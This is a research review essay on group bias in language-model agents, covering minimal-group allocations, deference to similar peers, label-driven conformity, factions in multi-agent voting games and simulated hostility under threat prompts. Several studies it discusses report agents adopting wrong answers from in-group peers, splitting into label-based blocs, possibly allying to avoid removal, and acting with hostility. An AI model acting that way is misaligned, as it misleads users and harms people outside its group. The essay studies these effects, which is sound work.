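The script with the stingy insider separates reciprocity from following the group's norm, and the 11 stronger OpenAI models reciprocated. Terra favored the generous outsider by 8.85 points even though groups favored themselves in the rest of the log. The four smallest OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 mini, followed the group instead. Chen interprets this as an individual's reputation overriding the group's norm in models capable enough to keep track of that reputation. An equally plausible interpretation for Terra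 and Astra is that reciprocity is the main motive and group norms matter only when the agent has no personal record to go on.

Decisions about strangers are better evidence for conformity, because the agent has no favor to return. But an agent might still reason that Blue agents have been good to it and that a new Blue agent deserves something in return. In Chen's experiment on changing groups, agents that had moved to another group chose between two strangers, one with the old group's label and one with the new group's. Agents in 14 of 15 models favored the new label, whereas gratitude toward the old group would have led them to favor the old one. The result also counts against attachment, though by then the agents had read several scripted rounds as members of the new group, which may have given them new favors to return.

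A test would separate reciprocity from conformity more clearly if an agent watched many exchanges in which it received nothing and members of its group favored one another. If both candidates had treated the agent equally well, an agent that reciprocates would split evenly between them, while one that conforms would favor its own group.

### Betrayal and four ways to repair it

Chen argues that if favoritism is conformity, the group's public stance should matter more to an agent than what individual members do to make amends. To test this, Chen followed the ten real rounds with five scripted rounds in which two named members of the agent's own group mistreated it and the rest went along. The agents then made allocations and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they identified with each group. Group identification is the in-group rating minus the out-group rating.

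The mistreatment turned group identification from strongly positive to negative in every OpenAI model, a drop of 3 to 9 points. In 12 of the 15 models, agents also gave much less to in-group members who had taken no active part, mostly keeping the points rather than giving them to the other group. When Chen let agents give up three of their ten points to leave the group, 92–100% did so in 14 models. Without mistreatment, in 13 models no agents gave up points to leave.

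In round 16, either the offenders apologized, they returned the points they had taken, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. The table gives the change in group identification from the end of the mistreatment to round 30.

| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.2 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
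| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.7 | +1.8 | +1.9 | +3.0 |

The reprimand worked best in 14 of 15 models. Terra's allocations recovered in the same order. By round 30, it favored the in-group by 2.3 points with no repair, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points, and 9.3 after a reprimand. The reprimand did not help the offenders. In the stronger models, the agent they had mistreated still gave them almost nothing, whichever repair Chen used.

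The conformity account predicts this, but so do other accounts. A person who felt attached to a group would probably also be more reassured by the group's support than by an apology from two bullies. Reciprocity fits too, because the members who issued the reprimand had defended the agent, and the agent may have favored them in return. Each repair also ran in its own set of only six societies per model, so small differences between an apology and returned points mean little.

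Agents that only watched members of their group mistreat another member also identified less with the group, though the drop was about half as large as the victim's. This is harder to explain by reciprocity, because nobody had harmed the observers. It supports Chen's view that observed behavior matters in itself, at least for what agents say about their group.

### The winner who shared the prize

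In one of Chen's experiments, a member of the agent's group won a tournament and shared the prize with the group. Agents' allocations to the group's other members were within 0.15 points of the control in every model except the two smallest. This contradicted Chen's prediction that agents would treat the whole group better after seeing one member's generosity.

Sharing did change how agents treated the winner. When the winner had cheated, Terra gave them nothing if they kept the prize and 5.6 points if they shared it. When a scandal involved no prize, its effect was also mostly limited to the cheater. Of 15 models, 14 gave nothing to a member caught cheating, and 14 changed their favoritism toward the rest of the group by less than a point.

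Chen proposes that one act changes an individual's reputation, whereas agents infer a norm from repeated behavior. This is plausible, but Chen offered this explanation after seeing the result, and it fits poorly with the repair experiment, in which a single reprimand changed how agents treated the group. The number of members involved may matter more than the number of occasions. Researchers could test this by comparing one member sharing five prizes with five members sharing one each.

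Some models could hardly favor their group more after a prize. Terra, for example, already gives nearly all of its points to the in-group once it has a history. GPT-4.1's favoritism was only about 6 points, which left room for an increase, so its lack of response is more informative. Reciprocity would also predict this result, since the agent owed thanks only to the winner.

### Are the models reciting an experiment?

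The minimal group experiment is one of the best-known studies in psychology, so a model might recognize it and act as participants are expected to. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made a general version of this objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. Data leakage means testing a model on material it was trained on. If the published results of a social experiment are in the training data, agents that reproduce those results may be repeating their training data.

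Barrie and Törnberg criticized a study by Flint Ashery and colleagues of a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and earn points by choosing the same word. Whole populations of agents settled on a shared word without central direction. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory. Most recognized a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge. They argue that disguising the words wouldn't help because a model can still recognize the structure of the game. A completely new game might help, but researchers would also have to show that people behave the same way in it.

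In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue that recognizing the game doesn't tell an agent which word the population will choose. They add that small committed minorities could overturn an established word, which shouldn't happen if agents were reproducing a memorized outcome. When asked, the models described a game against one opponent and recommended sticking to the first successful word, which would have made it harder for a whole population to agree. A model may also be able to name a game without using that knowledge while playing it.

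This defense works less well for the minimal group experiment, because researchers look for the same result in models that made Tajfel's experiment famous, whereas the naming game has no famous winning word. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede a similar problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other can reject it. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models' answers attributed their choices to the published literature.

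The reversed script is a good answer to the simplest form of the objection, that agents are only reciting the theory of minimal groups. Chen points out that an agent doing this would not favor the out-group just because its own group had. Recitation may still explain some of the favoritism agents show when they have only a group label. Once they have a history of interaction, the content of that history clearly matters more than the textbook result.

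A broader form of the objection still applies, because models are also trained on text about conformity and reciprocity. An agent that copies its group or reciprocates with a stranger may be reproducing a different part of the literature. Barrie and Törnberg note that research affects people in a similar way, since economics students are more likely to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. For a model trained on human writing, it may not be possible to separate what it has learned about social behavior from how it behaves.

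Agents may also favor their group because language models are good at continuing patterns, including the pattern in a log of allocations. After reading a script that contained only their own past choices, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models favored the in-group by 4.5 to 8.2 points. They had no group behavior to conform to and no favors to return, so they may simply have continued the sequence. Researchers could test this by replacing the agents in the log with inanimate objects, such as colored jars receiving coins, and asking Terra to fill two more. If Terra divided the coins just as unevenly, it would be misleading to call its behavior conformity.

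Muralidharan, Kwak and An, in *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), object to studies that treat agents' convergence on the same behavior as proof that a norm has emerged. They propose removing or changing one suspected mechanism at a time. Chen's scripts largely do this, because they change only the content of the history. Muralidharan and colleagues' questions include both what agents expect others to do and what agents think others approve of. Of these two, the scripts directly change only what agents expect others to do, while the public reprimand comes closer to changing what they think others approve of.

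Zhou and colleagues proposed validity principles for simulations of this kind in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025). According to Chen, they found that 90% of studies of language-model societies break at least one. The reversed script doesn't rule out that problem by itself, since a study with an unrealistic design can still produce a surprising result. Chen's agents divide points in identical societies where every member runs on the same model. Nobody has yet repeated the scripted histories with mixed models, or with ordinary work in place of points.

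## Do group labels affect whose answers agents accept and how well they cooperate?

Language-model agents adopt a wrong answer slightly more often when the peers who give it share their group label, and usually less often when those peers have a different one. In teams that have to agree on a decision, visible labels divide the agents into factions, and the teams take longer and fail more often. Favoritism may not explain all of this, because a description of a peer can also suggest expertise, and a label can give agents a convenient way to choose sides.

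### Wrong answers from similar and dissimilar peers

In the May 2026 preprint *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues gave an agent a persona and a multiple-choice question, then showed it the answers of two peers. The peers gave no reasons for their answers. Group membership here means having a similar persona. The researchers took personas from a public collection of synthetic Americans and had a language model write six variations of each, ranging in similarity from "completely unrelated" (0) to "almost same" (1). One peer came from the three most similar variations and the other from the three least similar. The similarity gap is the difference between the two peers' levels, so it ranges from 0.2 to 1.

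In the main test, both peers gave wrong answers, and each gave a different one. Lei and colleagues measured how often the agent adopted each peer's answer and subtracted one rate from the other:

tribe coefficient = rate of adopting the similar peer's wrong answer − rate of adopting the dissimilar peer's wrong answer

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o (a 2024 model) chose the more similar peer's wrong answer 20.8 percentage points more often than the other peer's when the similarity gap was 1. It chose the correct answer 52.8% of the time. If it chose one of the peers' answers in all the other trials, it chose the more similar peer's answer in 34.0% of trials and the other peer's in 13.2%. This means that when it followed a peer into error, it followed the more similar one about 72% of the time. With a similarity gap of 0.2, the same calculation gives rates of 21.9% and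 17.6%, which lowers that share to about 55%.

Lei and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. At the widest gap, all three models favored the similar peer on all six question sets in the detailed results, by 10 to 49 points. The largest figures are less reliable than they look, because the results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, probably come from only 23 trials per model. Every GPQA percentage at the widest gap is a multiple of 1/23. At the narrowest gap, the coefficient was often close to zero and sometimes negative.

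The effect was smaller when the agent heard from only one peer. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 38.3% of the time and a dissimilar peer's 30.8% of the time. For every model and question set, agents adopted the similar peer's wrong answer more often, by 2 to 12 percentage points. Both peers gave the same wrong answer, so its content can't explain the difference.

These adoption rates seem to include questions that the agent would have gotten wrong anyway, although Lei and colleagues say they analyzed only questions it had answered correctly on its own. If so, every wrong answer it adopted would be a new error, and the similar peer should have raised GPT-4o's error rate by at least 38.3 points. The reported increase was 20.1 points with the similar peer and 14.2 with the dissimilar one. The increase in errors is a better measure of influence than the adoption rate,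 and it puts the similar peer's advantage at 5.9 points.

When the researchers hid the peers' personas, the coefficient fell to around zero. As in Lee's simulations with hidden labels, this mainly confirms that nothing else in the setup, such as the order of the answers, produced the preference.

In another test, one of the peers was right. The table shows how often each model answered MMLU-Pro questions correctly at the widest similarity gap:

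| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignore correct answers from dissimilar peers. When one peer was a near-copy of the agent and the other a complete stranger, this fits DeepSeek-V3, which did no better when the dissimilar peer was right. But when only the dissimilar peer is right, the similar peer is still arguing for a wrong answer, which is the more tempting of the two, so accuracy can stay low even if the agent gives the dissimilar peer some weight. The effect also depends on the extreme contrast between the peers. When they differed least in their similarity to the agent, GPT-4o was right 71.9% of the time if the dissimilar peer had the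 correct answer and 72.9% if the similar peer did.

### Similarity or expertise

A persona contains much more information about a peer than its group membership. In Lei and colleagues' example prompt, the agent is a software engineer who values logical reasoning. The similar peer is a data scientist who emphasizes analytical thinking, and the dissimilar one is an artist who values intuition over technical analysis. Someone with no connection to any of them would sensibly trust the data scientist more than the artist on a technical question.

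This can't be the whole explanation if the agents' personas were as varied as the collection they came from. An agent playing an artist would have had another artist as its similar peer, and its dissimilar peer could have been an engineer, so the dissimilar peer would sometimes have had more relevant expertise. But a language model wrote the dissimilar personas to contrast with the originals, so the two kinds of peer may not have been equally expert on average. Results by occupation would help settle the question, but Lei and colleagues don't report them.

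The agent may also treat a similar peer's answer as a hint about how to play its role. If a model is trying to answer as a particular software engineer would, an almost identical engineer's answer is good evidence of what to write. This would produce a preference that grows with similarity, as Lei and colleagues found, without any group loyalty. Tajfel's experiments inspired the design, but these agents see a full description of each peer instead of only a group label.

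Lei and colleagues argue that the bias reflects identity and grows stronger when questions are hard for a model. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, an older exam benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy on its own correlated at −0.70 with its tribe coefficient. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that knows the answer rarely adopts anyone's wrong answer, so the difference between its two adoption rates has to be small. The similar peer's share of the adopted answers would better show whether difficulty makes the model favor that peer more. It is also reasonable for a model to rely more on a knowledgeable peer when it is unsure.

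Another of their tests used questions without a definite answer. The agent judged whether a premise supported a conclusion, and then each peer offered information that strengthened or weakened the case. GPT-4o gave more affirmative judgments when the strengthening information came from a similar peer. The researchers take this as evidence that the preference isn't a rational way to reduce uncertainty, but that doesn't follow, because a source's credibility still matters when the evidence is inconclusive.

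Race and gender are less likely than occupation to suggest expertise in physics. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 personas such as "woman", "trans man", "Black" or "Asian". In one task, two agents started with different answers to a GPQA question, one right and one wrong, and could then revise them. In the other, one agent tried to change another's position on a social or political claim. The researchers had the models generate the opening answers and arguments in advance, so they could change the personas without changing the words.

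Agents conformed more to a peer with the same persona in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the persuasion task, the conformity rate was 3 to 12 percentage points higher for same-persona pairs than for all pairs. For race, GPT-4o conformed to 69.8% of same-persona peers and 64.0% of all peers. The second figure includes same-persona peers, so the rate for peers of a different race must have been about 62%. In the problem-solving task, most differences were about two points or less, and Gemini conformed slightly less to same-race peers.

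Some personas were also more influential than others, regardless of who was listening. In the persuasion task on GPT-4o, an agent without a persona changed its position 66.4% of the time when a White persona argued with it, and at least 76.3% of the time for personas of every other race. Male personas tended to have less influence. These differences go against the idea that agents simply adopt the usual social hierarchy, and they are sometimes larger than agents' preference for their own group.

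Li and colleagues argue that competence can't explain their results, because the personas' accuracy on their own varied much less than the trust they received. This was true of Gemini's gender personas, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points and trust by 10.8, but accuracy varied more than trust in three of the six combinations of model and persona type. Their same-persona comparison doesn't need this argument, because every persona appears equally often as speaker and listener in both averages. A generally more convincing persona therefore raises both equally. This makes the comparison better evidence of favoritism than the tests in *Truth or Tribe*, although an agent could still be using a same-persona peer's opinion as a hint about its own role.

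### Majorities with a label

A meaningless label avoids most of these problems. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, preprint, September 2026) adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, in which people heard several others give the same obviously wrong answer before giving their own. Here the other participants were seven lines of text in the prompt, each giving a participant's number and an answer. The researchers tested 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, mostly from 2024, on nine sets of questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it got right without the other participants' answers. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to the majority's wrong answer.

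One sentence told the model which group it was in, and each peer's line carried a group label. There were three versions:

- The model belonged to Group Blue, and its peers belonged to Group Blue or Group Green.
- The model was an AI assistant, and its peers were AI assistants or human participants.
- The model belonged to its actual family, such as Llama, and its peers belonged to that family or were GPT models.

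All seven peers in a trial came from the same group. In a baseline condition, where the prompt didn't mention groups and the peers had no labels, the average conformity rate was 13.3%. The in-group boost is the increase above this rate when the peers share the model's label, and the out-group discount is the decrease below it when they have the other label.

| Labels | In-group majority | Boost (points) | Out-group majority | Discount (points) |
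|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 3.1 | 4.2% | 9.1 |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 4.2 | 11.8% | 1.4 |
| Model family | 16.4% | 3.1 | 6.9% | 6.4 |
| Average | 16.7% | 3.5 | 7.6% | 5.6 |

The boost for model families and the discount for human majorities were not statistically significant. People show a much larger effect. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% with an in-group majority and fell to 8% with an out-group majority.

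The Blue and Green results are the clearest evidence that a label itself matters. Neither color suggests expertise, the peers gave no arguments, and swapping the colors changed the results by less than one percentage point. The large discount is surprising, because the models were less willing to follow peers with an arbitrary color label than peers from a different model family.

The split of the gap between boost and discount depends on the baseline, which isn't entirely neutral. The labeled prompts add both the peers' labels and a sentence about groups. If that sentence makes a model less likely to accept any peer's answer, the comparison understates the boost and overstates the discount. This may have happened with Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, which conformed 40.8% of the time in the baseline and less often with every kind of label, including its own group's. Excluding this model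 raises the boost to between 3.8 and 4.6 points and makes it significant for all three kinds of label. A better baseline would keep the sentence about groups and say that the seven peers belong to neither group.

The same issue makes the results for majorities labeled as human hard to interpret. Models conformed to these majorities about as often as to unlabeled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to take human input seriously may cancel their usual tendency to give out-group answers less weight. They also note that models may have assumed the unlabeled "participants" were human, in which case the human label added no information.

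The majority was always wrong, so a model that gave an out-group majority less weight was more accurate, and the discount isn't hostility either. To measure how much the discount hurts accuracy when the out-group is right, researchers would have to show the model a correct out-group majority on questions it had gotten wrong alone and check how often it accepted the correction.

### One correct peer in the other group

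In Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when just one other person gave the correct answer. Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one, which they call an ally. Without labels, the ally made almost no difference on average, and conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%. With labels, the ally's group mattered:

| Wrong majority | No ally | In-group ally | Out-group ally |
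|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When the majority shared the model's label, a correct answer from an outsider made the model more likely to give the wrong one. The effect was smaller when the outsider was human. When one human contradicted six AI assistants, the model's conformity to the wrong answer rose from 17.4% to 20.0%.

The model may be avoiding the correct answer because the out-group member gave it. Alternatively, the labels may affect the model more when one of the seven differs, because the list then contrasts two groups. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the out-group member give a wrong answer that differs from the majority's. If the contrast is responsible, conformity to the majority should rise about as much as it does when the out-group member answers correctly. If the model is avoiding the out-group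 member's answer, conformity should rise less or not at all, because that answer is no longer the correct one.

Soffer and colleagues got most of these results by telling the models to reply with only a letter. When they asked for reasoning first, baseline conformity fell to 6.7%. Conformity was 8.1% with an in-group majority and 5.6% with an out-group one, and neither differed significantly from the baseline. Only the Blue and Green labels still produced a significant in-group boost (1.2 points) and out-group discount (2.0 points). The outsider's correct answer no longer increased conformity. The label therefore seems to matter most when a model answers immediately, although the models also conformed so rarely after reasoning that there was less room for a gap to appear.

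To compare group membership with credibility, the researchers labeled peers by whether they had a safety credential, such as having passed a safety audit. In one version, the prompt didn't mention whether the model itself had the credential, so the peers differed in credibility but not in their relation to the model. Conformity was 19.6% with a credentialed majority and 6.2% with an uncredentialed one. When the model had the credential too, conformity to a credentialed majority rose to 23.5%. This increase of about 4 points is close to the increase from a shared color.

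The credential mattered more than group membership when the two conflicted. A model without the credential conformed no more than the baseline to a majority that also lacked it. These results suggest that group membership has a modest effect in addition to credibility, and that expertise could easily account for much of the preference in *Truth or Tribe*, where personas carry far more information than a single credential.

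### Teams that have to agree

Scripted peers can't respond to a model or be influenced by it. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues instead let agents talk to one another in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a September 2026 preprint. Their experiments used groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents running on open models from three, four or five families, including Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron and Qwen.

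The agents played two games in which the whole group succeeds or fails together. In each round, each agent votes and sends a message to two peers. In Leader Election, the group succeeds if at least 75% of the agents vote for the same candidate. In Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one another, and each removal requires about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of the smallest family before time runs out. Neither game rewards agents for supporting their own family.

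Depending on the condition, the researchers showed the agents everyone's true model family, shuffled the family names so that every agent had a false one, replaced the names with colors, or showed no labels. They ran each configuration 50 times.

To find out whether the agents split into groups, Del Giudice and colleagues built an agreement graph, a network in which the connections represent influence. The weight of the connection from agent A to agent B is

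weight = rounds in which B's next vote matched A's ÷ rounds in which A messaged B

If A messages B in four rounds and B votes the same way afterward in three of them, the weight is 0.75. The researchers first checked whether the average weight was higher between agents with the same label. They then used a standard algorithm to find clusters of agents with strong connections, and scored how closely those clusters matched the labels. The score, called adjusted mutual information, compares the observed overlap with what chance would produce:

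score = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) ÷ (maximum overlap − overlap expected by chance)

It is about 0 when the clusters have nothing to do with the labels and 1 when they match exactly. With 12 agents and equal numbers from each family, the scores were:

| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.06 | 0.05 |
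| True family names | True families | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled colors | Colors shown | 0.21 | 0.75 |

The agents therefore grouped themselves by the labels they saw. An affinity between models of the same family can't explain this, because agents without labels didn't cluster by family, and agents with false labels followed the false ones. Most agents probably didn't know their true family. When the researchers asked four of the models which family they belonged to, the models named the right one in 35% of answers. After being given a false label, they repeated it in 78%. The scores for colors also show that the effect doesn't require the reputations of particular AI companies.

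The clusters reflect both whose opinions agents accept and whom they choose to message. The clustering step counts how many times two agents' votes matched after a message, so a pair that talks more often can have a stronger connection even if each message is no more persuasive. The comparison of average weights has a similar problem. It counts pairs that never made contact as zero, so a group could score high because its agents mostly wrote to peers with the same label. The researchers also found that each model was more likely to repeat a peer's vote if the peer had the same visible label. But they measured this after the agent had read its messages, so whom it had heard from could still affect the result.

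These experiments come close to testing Caticha and colleagues' previously untested theory that small biases at each meeting divide a whole population. The split along visible labels fits the theory. But the theory also predicts that unbiased agents will form opposed camps unrelated to any label, and the unlabeled groups usually reached agreement.

### The cost of visible labels

Averaged across the games, groups that could see true family names took about 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The averages hide large differences:

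| Game and number of agents | Success without labels | Success with labels | Rounds without labels | Rounds with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion, 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |

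The averages for success and rounds leave out the last row, where almost every group failed with or without labels. The drop in success comes disproportionately from Exclusion with 12 agents. In the other four settings, average success fell from just over 99% to about 89%. Rounds increased more in Leader Election, partly because many Exclusion games were already close to the 20-round limit.

Shuffled names usually hurt performance less than true ones in groups of 9 or 12. In Leader Election with 12 agents, groups with shuffled names succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 86% for groups with true names. Agents from the same family probably respond similarly, so camps may be harder to break up when their members share both a name and an underlying model. The researchers don't report how the color labels affected performance, so it is unclear whether a meaningless label hurts it as much.

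Del Giudice and colleagues also gave the groups a task with a correct answer. The agents discussed a GPQA question while electing a leader, whose answer became the group's. With labels, the success rate fell from 82% to 75% for groups of 9 and from 72% to 64% for groups of 12. A group also failed if it didn't elect anyone, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agents reasoned less well. Reporting accuracy only for the groups that elected a leader would show whether labels also led them to choose worse answers.

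### A bias or a way to coordinate?

In Leader Election, an agent has to choose among candidates it knows almost nothing about. Without labels, it can initially tell them apart only by their numbers. With labels, it can narrow the options by voting for a candidate who shares its own, and it might expect others with that label to do the same. An agent could do this without preferring its own group. But if twelve agents in four families of three all follow this rule, they split into four blocs and elect no leader. The labels would then cause harm by giving the agents several competing ways to coordinate instead of one.

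The agents' messages fit this explanation fairly well. When true names were visible, about 60% of messages in Leader Election mentioned a model family, and many discussed blocs and vote counts. In one excerpt with shuffled names, an agent told it was a Gemma model campaigned for "a unified GPT front" and warned another agent that its candidacy was splitting the vote. The agent used the labels to work out who might win and supported a bloc other than its own.

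Other results are harder to explain as coordination. Some groups had unequal numbers of agents from each family, so agents who only wanted agreement could have backed a candidate from the largest family. That should have made the clusters match the labels less closely. Yet in Leader Election with 12 agents and true names, the match score was nearly the same with unequal families (0.30) as with equal ones (0.31). The agents may have failed to see the better strategy, but they weren't using the labels efficiently.

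The prompts may also have given the agents a reason to care who won. Del Giudice and colleagues describe the games as having no stakes, because no agent gains anything from its family's success. But in Leader Election, agents are told that the leader will be the group's only channel of communication with humans and will pass on the humans' orders. That could easily lead an agent to want a leader similar to itself. In Exclusion, removed agents stop participating, and the target size leaves just enough places for one of the smallest families to survive intact. A model trained on many stories about such games might form an alliance to stay in, even though the prompt mentions no reward for surviving.

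Coordination can't explain every effect of a label. In the conformity experiments, the model answered alone, its peers were lines of text, and nobody benefited from agreement. A color label still changed how often the model accepted a wrong answer, though only by a few points in most conditions. The camps in the team games could have started with a similarly small preference that grew as the agents exchanged messages, or with no preference at all.

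Researchers could test this by giving agents an equally easy way to coordinate that is unrelated to labels, such as a suggestion to back the lowest-numbered candidate when undecided. If agents had used the labels only to coordinate, the camps should disappear. Researchers could also ask each agent to name the best representative once, in private, with no messages and no need for agreement. If agents still chose candidates with their own label more often than chance, coordination couldn't explain that preference.

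## When do agents turn hostile to another group?

Language-model agents sometimes turn hostile when their prompts repeatedly describe another group as a threat to them. Otherwise, they mostly help their own side more, avoid the other side or leave. Whether they would give up anything to harm another group is still unknown, because agents in the main experiments either lose nothing by acting hostile or have no way to do harm.

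### A task that could reveal hostility

Most allocation tasks can't separate hostility from favoritism, because every point the agent gives to one side is a point the other doesn't get. Letting the agent keep points for itself doesn't solve the problem. An agent that keeps four points, gives six to its own side and none to the other may be indifferent to the other side, which hasn't lost anything it already had.

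A better task would let the agent destroy points and would include a peer from a neutral third group. Suppose the agent and three peers start with ten points each. The agent can spend up to two of its own points, and each point it spends either adds three to a peer's score or removes three. Different motives would then lead to different final scores:

| What the agent wants | Agent | In-group peer | Neutral peer | Out-group peer |
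|---|---|---|---|---|
| To keep its points | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| To help its own group | 8 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| To harm the out-group | 8 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| To put its group ahead of all others | 8 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| To help its own group and harm the out-group | 8 | 13 | 10 | 7 |

The in-group peer finishes six points ahead of the out-group peer whether the agent helps the in-group peer, harms the out-group peer or does both, but the individual scores differ. The neutral peer's score shows whether the agent is hostile to the out-group in particular. The last row shows parochial altruism in the narrow sense, since the agent gives up points both to help its own group and to harm the other.

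### A town under threat

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) gave agents many more ways to be hostile. The researchers simulated a town of 25 agents, each with a job, a home and a personality. Over three simulated days, the agents made plans, moved around, talked to one another and remembered what had happened. All ran on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The researchers randomly assigned each agent to Group A or Group B, labels with no other meaning.

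They then varied two kinds of threat separately. Material threat, which they call "realistic" threat, concerns physical safety and income, while symbolic threat concerns values and traditions. Throughout each run, every agent had four statements in its memory and perceptions, two about each kind of threat. With material threat alone, an agent read that it strongly felt physically and economically threatened by the other group, but did not feel that its values or traditions were under threat. With symbolic threat alone, the statements affirmed the threat to values and traditions and denied the physical and economic one. The other two conditions affirmed both threats or denied both. They ran each condition ten times.

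A larger model, Mistral Large, classified whether each of the agents' logged actions was hostile to a member of the other group. In one hostile action, an agent arrived late at a discussion, interrupted it and shouted about a plan to dismantle Group B. The classification prompt defined hostility as aggressive, harmful or hateful behavior, with examples ranging from physical attacks to trolling. The examples also included discrimination, so the measure may include some acts that only favored the agent's own group.

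Abdurahman and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the threats affected the hourly rate of hostile acts:

log(expected hostile acts ÷ all acts) = … + 0.33 × material + 0.16 × symbolic − 0.15 × (material × symbolic)

The omitted terms include time, earlier hostility and recent contact between the groups. Both threats increased hostility, but material threat increased it more. Symbolic threat added almost nothing when material threat was also present, because 0.16 and −0.15 nearly cancel. Hostility peaked early and then tended to decline.

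Hostile acts were rare, however. The intercept of the regression for the whole town implies a rate of very roughly one in a thousand actions, including eating, sleeping and walking around. The intercept for individual agents implies a rate closer to one in 19,000 for a typical agent, so a few agents probably committed most of the hostile acts. Threat also explained little of the difference between agents. The correlation between material threat and an agent's rate of hostile acts over the three days was only 0.05.

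### Does the threat cause the hostility?

The researchers assigned the threat statements at random, so the statements caused the difference in hostility. But the statements changed what agents were told they felt, not whether the other group was dangerous. Constantly reminding an agent that it feels physically threatened is close to telling it what kind of character to play. An experiment in which one group took the other's food or money would be better evidence about material conflict.

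Agents in the comparison condition were told four times that they did not feel threatened, which may have made them more peaceful than agents given no statements about threat. The coefficients therefore compare telling agents that they feel threatened with telling them that they don't. Testing whether group membership alone produces any hostility would require a condition with groups but no statements about threat.

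Abdurahman and colleagues also looked for the link between threat and hostility inside the model. They compared its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, when it wrote hostile and non-hostile responses, and used the average difference as a direction associated with hostility. They found directions for the two threats in the same way, by comparing statements that asserted a threat with statements that denied it. They could then steer the model by adding one of these directions to its activations, and see how its behavior changed.

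Steering toward hostility raised the average hostility of the model's responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. This is unsurprising, since the direction came from hostile responses. Steering toward a threat is more informative, and it also increased hostility, but by much less. Symbolic threat had a somewhat larger effect (*d* = 0.78) than material threat (*d* = 0.55), whereas material threat had the larger effect in the town. The steering results therefore support a link between threat and hostility, but not the claim that material threat matters more.

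### More bias without much more hostility

Agents also rated whether members of their own group were more moral, trustworthy, competent and kind than members of the other group. Symbolic threat increased this bias more than material threat did (0.39 against 0.28), even though it increased hostile acts less. Across agents, symbolic threat correlated at 0.74 with biased attitudes but only 0.03 with hostile acts. This fits Brewer's distinction between favoritism and hostility in people. However, the ratings compare the two groups directly, so they can't separate a high opinion of one from a low opinion of the other.

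Biased attitudes predicted more hostile acts an hour later. Abdurahman and colleagues conclude that symbolic threat increases hostility entirely through this bias. They estimate the direct effect of symbolic threat at zero, but the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.21. The direct effect of material threat was 0.17, so symbolic threat may have one just as large. The researchers also didn't assign attitudes at random, so their causal claim about bias is weaker than the one about the threat statements.

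Agents were less hostile after an hour with more non-hostile contact between the groups (a coefficient of −0.46), but something else, such as where the agents were, could have affected both. In a second set of 160 simulations, the researchers gave the groups separate neighborhoods in half of the runs. Segregation reduced both non-hostile contact and hostility in the town as a whole. Even if contact calms agents, those in segregated towns presumably met fewer members of the other group and so had fewer opportunities to be hostile.

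The choice of model limits how far these results apply. In preliminary tests, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility entirely or refused to produce negative behavior between groups, so Abdurahman and colleagues chose Mistral, which had fewer such restrictions. Their simulations therefore show how a relatively permissive model behaves when it is told it feels threatened.

### Camps without assigned groups

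Agents can also divide into camps when nobody assigns them to groups. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated networks of 1,000 agents, mainly using GPT-3.5, now an old model. The agents in each network discussed either party support, gun control or an abortion ban. They had no assigned background, only an initial opinion on a five-point scale from left to right, and 40% of them started out neutral.

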